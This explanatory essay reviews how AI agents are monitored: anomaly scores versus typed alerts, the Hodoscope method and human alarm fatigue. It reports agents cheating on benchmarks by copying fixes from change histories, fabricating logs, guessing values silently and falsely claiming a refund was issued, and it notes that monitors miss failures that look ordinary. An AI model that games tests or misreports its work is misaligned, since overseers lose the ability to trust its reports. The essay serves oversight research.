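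But a real loop would produce a reading that high less than once in a billion billion runs. The confidence is misplaced because a forced choice depends only on which known type fits best, not on how well it fits. *DISC*'s accuracy at naming image shifts is not evidence of accuracy in this situation, because the researchers supplied the types in advance.

The obvious remedy is a category called "other", but a monitor needs some way to decide when to use it. Let m(x) be how often the monitor expects to see a reading x, adding together ordinary runs and every known type of failure in their usual proportions. Let ε be the share of runs with an unknown failure. Nobody has examples of these failures, so suppose the designers assume that their readings are spread evenly over a wide range, with a constant density c. Bayes' rule then gives

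P(other | x) = εc / (εc + m(x)).

Since ε and c are fixed, the chance of "other" depends only on m(x). Flagging "other" when this chance is high therefore means flagging runs with low m(x), which are unlikely under everything the monitor models. So the typed monitor still uses a single general anomaly score to detect unknown failures. If the designers had a better idea of what unknown failures look like, they would replace c with a density that varies with x, but the decision would still depend on one number, the ratio of that density to m(x).

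Suppose one run in 1,000 has an unknown failure, loops and early exits each make up 0.5% of runs, and the designers spread the unknown failures evenly between −50 and +50. At +12, the chance of "other" is almost 100%. At +3 it is about 0.2%, so the monitor does not confuse loops with something new. At 0 it is below 0.01%, so the monitor would still miss the agent that fabricated an average-looking log. The monitor can identify unknown failures only if they look unusual in something it measures.

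Language models can choose "other" without calculating any of this, because their training data describes many kinds of misconduct. But they must first detect that something is wrong, which Gemini failed to do with the padded lists.

A complete monitor needs a detector for each type of failure that people understand and a general score, with its own threshold, for the rest. This partly satisfies the defenders of a single score. An alert from the general score doesn't show what repair is needed, so the sensible default is for a person to review the session. OpenAI's developer alerts can already omit the type of failure, since their category field can be empty.

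### Comparing groups of actions

General anomaly scores are of limited practical use because most unusual behaviour is harmless. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) therefore looks for actions that are common in one group of runs and rare in others, such as runs of different models on the same test or of one model on different tasks. If only one model has found a way to cheat, its cheating should stand out from what the other models do, even if it cheats so often that cheating is normal for that model.

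Such cheating can look innocent on its own. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents read a project's change history, which contained the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve. Zhong and colleagues showed an action of this kind to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the exploit only after reading a report that described it.

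Hodoscope first splits every run into individual actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project-specific names. Another model turns the summaries into vectors, and an algorithm places them on a flat map where similar actions lie close together. For each group of actions, such as those from one model, the program estimates the density in each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. If 6% of one model's actions fall in a small area, compared with 1% and 0% for two other models, the difference is 5.5 percentage points. The map shows such areas in red, and a person clicks on points in them to read the original actions.

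The program can also rank the actions for review. It gives each action a single score by multiplying a weight based on the density difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't read many similar actions. The program uses this score only to choose what the reviewer reads next, and the reviewer decides whether the action is misbehaviour and what to call it.

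Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Outlier detector | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Reviewing with Hodoscope meant looking at between a sixth and a twenty-third as many actions as reviewing in random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tasks only by cheating. On the other two benchmarks, the misbehaviour formed a dense enough cluster that looking at each group's most common kinds of action worked almost as well.

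The outlier detector ranks actions by how poorly they fit the clusters formed by the other groups, so it is a kind of general anomaly score. It beat random order on two of the benchmarks but took three times as long as random order on SWE-bench, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its best setting. Zhong and colleagues point out that it cannot tell a one-off oddity from a pattern that one group repeats. An "other" category filled with whatever looks strange could have the same problem.

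These figures measure search under favourable conditions. They count only actions in the group that contains the misbehaviour, but a real reviewer might spend time on several innocent groups first. They also assume that the reviewer recognises the misbehaviour on sight, which Claude did not. Only the Commit0 search found something new. Two of the three Hodoscope researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench and already knew how agents cheat on it. Other people had already reported the SWE-bench exploit, although the researchers did that search blind.

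That makes Commit0 better evidence. The benchmark asks agents to rewrite code that its makers have removed, but the original code was still in the change history. Hodoscope showed an unusual cluster of history searches by MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50% to 19%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. All the scores are consistent with a test of 16 tasks. If it had 16, the four models lost only two tasks each, some of which could be chance, while MiniMax-M2.5 lost five. Its longer running time also suggests that it had been copying.

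Each of the three investigations took the researchers at most ten minutes of reading and at most 12 actions. But Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison. If every model cheats in the same way, their densities cancel out. A single run with a unique failure may also be too small to form a visible cluster, so the method is better suited to finding repeated failures than rare ones.

Once people have named a new type of failure, they can teach it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the prompts of four monitors. The AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for GPT-5.4 nano. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the four, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-5.4 mini's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%.

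The researchers suggest that the examples made the strongest monitor focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own judgement. If so, it may be safer to give the new examples to a separate detector and leave the general monitor's prompt unchanged. They did not test this, but it would preserve the general monitor's ability to detect exploits that nobody has named yet.

### Using people's reactions

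Unnamed failures can also be found by looking at how people respond to them. Sheahan had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then work out whether the assistant had caused it. The judges quoted their evidence, and AI models grouped the diagnoses by theme. Like the density difference in Hodoscope, the change in mood is used to select cases for closer examination, and the failures are named afterwards.

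Some of the failures would be hard to list in advance. In one conversation, the assistant ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step, though any one of these questions would have been harmless. In another, a user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the assistant wrote one that removed entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the program and complained that all the data was gone.

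Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to examine first, but too weak a signal to justify an alarm by itself. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, for example, 2% of these would, and if the monitor flagged them all, 98% of the flags would be false alarms. The monitor has to rely mostly on the judge's diagnosis to identify the real violations.

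On a test set with expert labels, more capable judges were better both at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching the experts' severity ratings, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. Problem cases were more common in the test than in ordinary use, so a larger share of the judges' alerts would probably be false in practice. As a further check, the judges compared conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 without a list of expected faults. They found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 but more problems with its tone, which matched users' public complaints.

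The method can catch a failure for the wrong reason. It flagged a conversation in which the assistant had helped write a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The mood signal came from the distress in the message itself, and Sheahan calls the discovery fortunate. The method is also likely to miss failures that please people, such as when an agent falsely reports that it has issued a refund.

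## What detailed alerts cost the people who read them

A team that discovers a new kind of failure can build a detector for it, but every detector also flags some normal sessions, which people then have to read. Suppose 20 of an operator's 100,000 sessions contain a failure, and one detector catches 90% of the failures and flags 0.1% of the normal sessions. The operator then replaces it with ten independent detectors, one for each kind of failure. Together they still catch 90% of the failures, but each one flags 0.1% of the normal sessions.

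| | One detector | Ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 995 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 1.8% |
| Reading time at five minutes per alert | 10 hours | 84 hours |

Together, the ten detectors flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%, of the normal sessions. Even if they caught all 20 failures, the operator would get about 895 more false alerts and catch two more failures. This calculation assumes that the detectors' false alerts are independent, which is close to the worst case. Detectors built on the same language model would probably flag many of the same normal sessions, so fewer normal sessions would be flagged in total.

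An operator who can tolerate false alerts on about 1% of normal sessions has to divide that allowance among the detectors. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution and a failure raises one detector's reading by three standard deviations. That detector catches 75% of these failures if it can use the whole 1%. If ten detectors split the allowance equally, it can flag only 0.1% of normal sessions and catches 46%.

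A single score would not necessarily do better. A designer can reach the 75% catch rate only by knowing which measurement the failure will affect. If it could affect any one of ten, a score that averages them catches only 8% at the same total false alarm rate. A score that takes the largest of the ten does about as well as separate detectors, because it passes the threshold whenever any measurement does. Recording which measurement was largest would turn this score into an alert that names the type of failure without adding false alarms, so the extra false alarms come from watching for more kinds of failure.

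An alert that names the failure may also save time, because the reader knows where to look first. But a reader with the same ten hours to get through the ten detectors' alerts would have only about 35 seconds for each.

AI systems that fail about equally often can still require different amounts of reading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 100,000 sessions, that would be a difference of 9,600 reviews.

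### How false alarms change people's behaviour

Most of the controlled experiments on alarms use simulated cockpits and control rooms, so applying their results to people who read AI transcripts is an extrapolation. The distinction between compliance and reliance carries over easily, though. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. For someone overseeing AI agents, compliance means investigating the flagged sessions and reliance means leaving the others alone.

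In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed failures should reduce only reliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 main trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key.

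The students worked in four groups. One had no automatic aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the fourth's missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials. In the table, sensitivity measures how well the students told failures from normal trials, and higher is better.

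| Aid | Average response time to a failure | Response time when the aid correctly raised an alarm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid raised false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They responded more slowly even to correct alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted about a third of the false ones. But students whose aid often missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

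False alarms also reduced reliance. While the aid was silent, the students who had received many false alarms should have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. Instead, their tracking was much worse than with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that students may have come to see the aid as generally unreliable, without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. Another possible reason is that alarms interrupted this group much more often, since it heard 72 and the group with misses heard eight.

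If general distrust is the explanation, one noisy detector could make people doubt nine good ones. Typed alerts might instead let people discount the noisy type and keep trusting the rest. The experiment had only one type of alarm, so it cannot show which would happen.

How often alarms are correct strongly affects whether people act on them. In another laboratory experiment, only 8% of participants responded to nearly every alarm when half the alarms were correct, but 90% did when nine in ten were. Participants were much more likely to ignore nearly all the alarms when fewer than about 40% were correct. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and the related problem in hospitals is called alarm fatigue. Where dangerous events are rare, often fewer than 30% of alarms are correct, even when the alarm system is sensitive.

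Both columns of the opening table are below that level, at 15% and 1.8%. A reviewer whose job is to read alerts may be more persistent than a volunteer with a second task, but the calculation of 18 failures caught depends on someone reading every alert carefully, and the experiments give good reason to doubt that this would happen.

### Alarms that show how certain they are

One response to the cry-wolf effect is a likelihood alarm, which shows how probable a fault is. It might use an amber light for a possible fault and a red one for a probable fault. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea on only four people, who did a tracking task while checking sets of four numbers for a signal. They found that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily demand more of it.

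In a later, larger experiment, sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked 100 containers for faults. The system raised 68 alerts. Half of the participants saw every alert as a red alarm. The others saw 16 red alarms, of which 14 were correct, and 52 amber warnings, which were much less reliable. Some participants in each half could also check a container before deciding whether to repair it.

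| | Single alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when no check was possible | about two thirds | 99% | 31% |
| Checked first, when a check was possible | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people couldn't check the containers, those with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups decided equally well, but those with the graded alarm had more time to order supplies. The second case is closer to AI oversight, because a reviewer can usually open the session. It suggests that a measure of certainty may save reviewers time without making their decisions more accurate. But checking a container took very little effort and always gave a definite answer, whereas a long transcript can leave a careful reader unsure.

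More levels do not always help. In another experiment with the same simulated plant, 59 people worked without the option to check. Each used one of four systems: a sensitive alarm that was right 43% of the time, a cautious alarm that was right 69% of the time, or a graded alarm with either two or three levels of alert. Given the accuracy the experimenters built in, the cautious alarm must have missed about a quarter of the faulty containers, and the sensitive one about 4%.

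People with the cautious alarm still missed the fewest faults, because they acted on every alarm. Many people with the sensitive alarm ignored some correct alarms. The 14 people who had three levels of alert largely treated them as a yes or no. Ten ignored most of the lowest warnings, and seven treated the middle level like a full alarm.

These results are good evidence for using a single score when people only have to choose whether to act, as they did in these experiments. None of the experiments tested what people lose when an alarm merges different types of failure, because the alarms varied in certainty but always concerned the same fault.

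People's opinions of an alarm system are also a poor guide to how well it works. When researchers tested several alarm designs with plant operators, the designs had only modest effects on performance, partly because the operators adapted how they gathered information. The operators' ratings of the designs differed more than their performance did. A team that asks its reviewers whether they like typed alerts will therefore not find out whether the alerts help them catch failures.

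### A general alarm followed by a specific message

Airliner cockpits combine a general alarm with one that identifies the type of problem. *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, requires alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do. It also sorts alerts by urgency. A warning requires pilots to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately and respond later, and an advisory requires them to be aware of a condition and may require a later response.

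The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) describes a typical design in which a master light and a master sound first get the pilots' attention. A message then identifies the condition and should lead them to the right checklist. The master alarm is almost the same for every fault, so it is easy to recognise, and the message supplies the detail needed to choose a response. An AI monitor could similarly put its alerts in one queue, ordered by urgency, and name the suspected failure mode in each.

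The guidance makes an exception when pilots have no time to read a message. Alerts for dangerous wind or for flying too close to the ground have their own voice or sound, such as a command to "pull up". Even an alert like this may be too slow when an AI agent is about to delete a database, because a person has to notice it and react. An automatic stop would be a better first response.

The FAA also tries to limit the number of alerts that pilots face at once. Under its guidance, designers should present the most urgent alert first, play only one alert sound at a time, and suppress alerts that are unnecessary in the current phase of flight. When one problem sets off several others, a single higher-level alert may replace the resulting messages. The FAA warns that frequent false alerts can lead a crew to ignore a real one. It also treats a misleading alert as a hazard in itself, so pilots should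 have no foreseeable way to misread which engine a fire warning refers to.

### One fault and several alerts

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when one fault produces several specific alerts. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the pilots' alerts in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

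On both aircraft, a left-side sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS responded by moving the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, it did this more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The false reading also made the captain's control column vibrate, which normally warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed.

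Each of these alerts reported a real discrepancy, but none directed the pilots to the most urgent action, which was to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same fault. They disconnected the motor, worked through three checklists and landed.

Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The test moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots received none of the other alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. It recommended standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.

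These accidents do not show how much harm the extra alerts did. The NTSB was working from preliminary information, and it noted that design, training and previous experience can all affect how pilots respond. The accidents are not evidence for a single alarm either, because the Ethiopian pilots also received a master caution, which signalled a problem without identifying its cause.

Similar confusion has occurred elsewhere. French investigators found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew of Air France flight 447 diagnose blocked speed sensors before the plane crashed in 2009. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. During the accident, the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind.

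An AI agent with one broken tool might likewise set off alerts for a tool error, a loop and an unfinished task. A reader who treated these as three failures could spend time rewriting the agent's instructions when only the tool needed repair. Sorting alerts by severity would not prevent this, as Boston and colleagues' 220 copies of one false lead show, but grouping them by cause might. Designers should also test detectors together, because the people on duty will see all the alerts that a real fault sets off.

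### People overseeing AI agents

The evidence for the cry-wolf effect, the benefits of graded alarms and the danger of several alerts at once comes from other fields, and researchers have tested fewer of these effects on people who oversee AI. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies. Yet people do much of this checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

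People often miss unflagged faults in an agent's work, even when they can see all of it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

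Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Experience helped, but even the most advanced programmers fixed only 57%.

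Participants readily recognised the faults that the failed checks revealed. Like a typed alert, each failed check signalled a failure and came with an explanation. But participants also could not move on until the checks passed, so the experiment does not show how much the explanation helped. A fair test would give some people only the failed check and others the explanation as well.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small, and overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure. An occasional real alert is therefore unlikely to keep reviewers watchful for long.

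In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much detail people need. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants read the agent's usual step-by-step record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed.

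The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written answer with links to the evidence
- a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The flowchart often made a wrong answer look convincing because its steps seemed reasonable. The checklist is the closest of the three to a typed alert, since it can show which requirement the agent failed to meet, but it took the longest to use. Each format also came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

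Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display based mainly on the checklist and compared it with the original one. With the new display, people found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. But the gain in speed without a clear gain in accuracy resembles the result for graded alarms when people could check the containers.

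The increase in confidence is worrying for typed alerts because a detailed, well-organised report can give people the impression that someone has already done the checking. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computerised decision support. If an alert names one failure, a reader may confirm it and stop looking. In the session where the agent skipped two orders and also misread a quantity, a reader alerted to one of these failures could miss the other.

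None of these experiments compared a wrong label with no label, but a rough calculation shows how accurate labels need to be. Suppose a correct label saves a reader 10 minutes, while a wrong one wastes 15 minutes before the reader discards it. Labels then save time on average only if more than 60% are correct. At 62%, which is how often DISC correctly named the type of unfamiliar ImageNet photograph, the average saving would be half a minute. At 90%, it would be 7.5 minutes.

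The calculation assumes that the reader eventually notices the mistake. A reader who trusts a false explanation, like those the small monitor gave for the padded order lists, might apply the wrong repair and close the case. Linking each label to the log entries behind it would make such mistakes easier to notice. Researchers could measure the effect of labels by giving reviewers the same flagged sessions with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and recording how long they take and which repair they choose.
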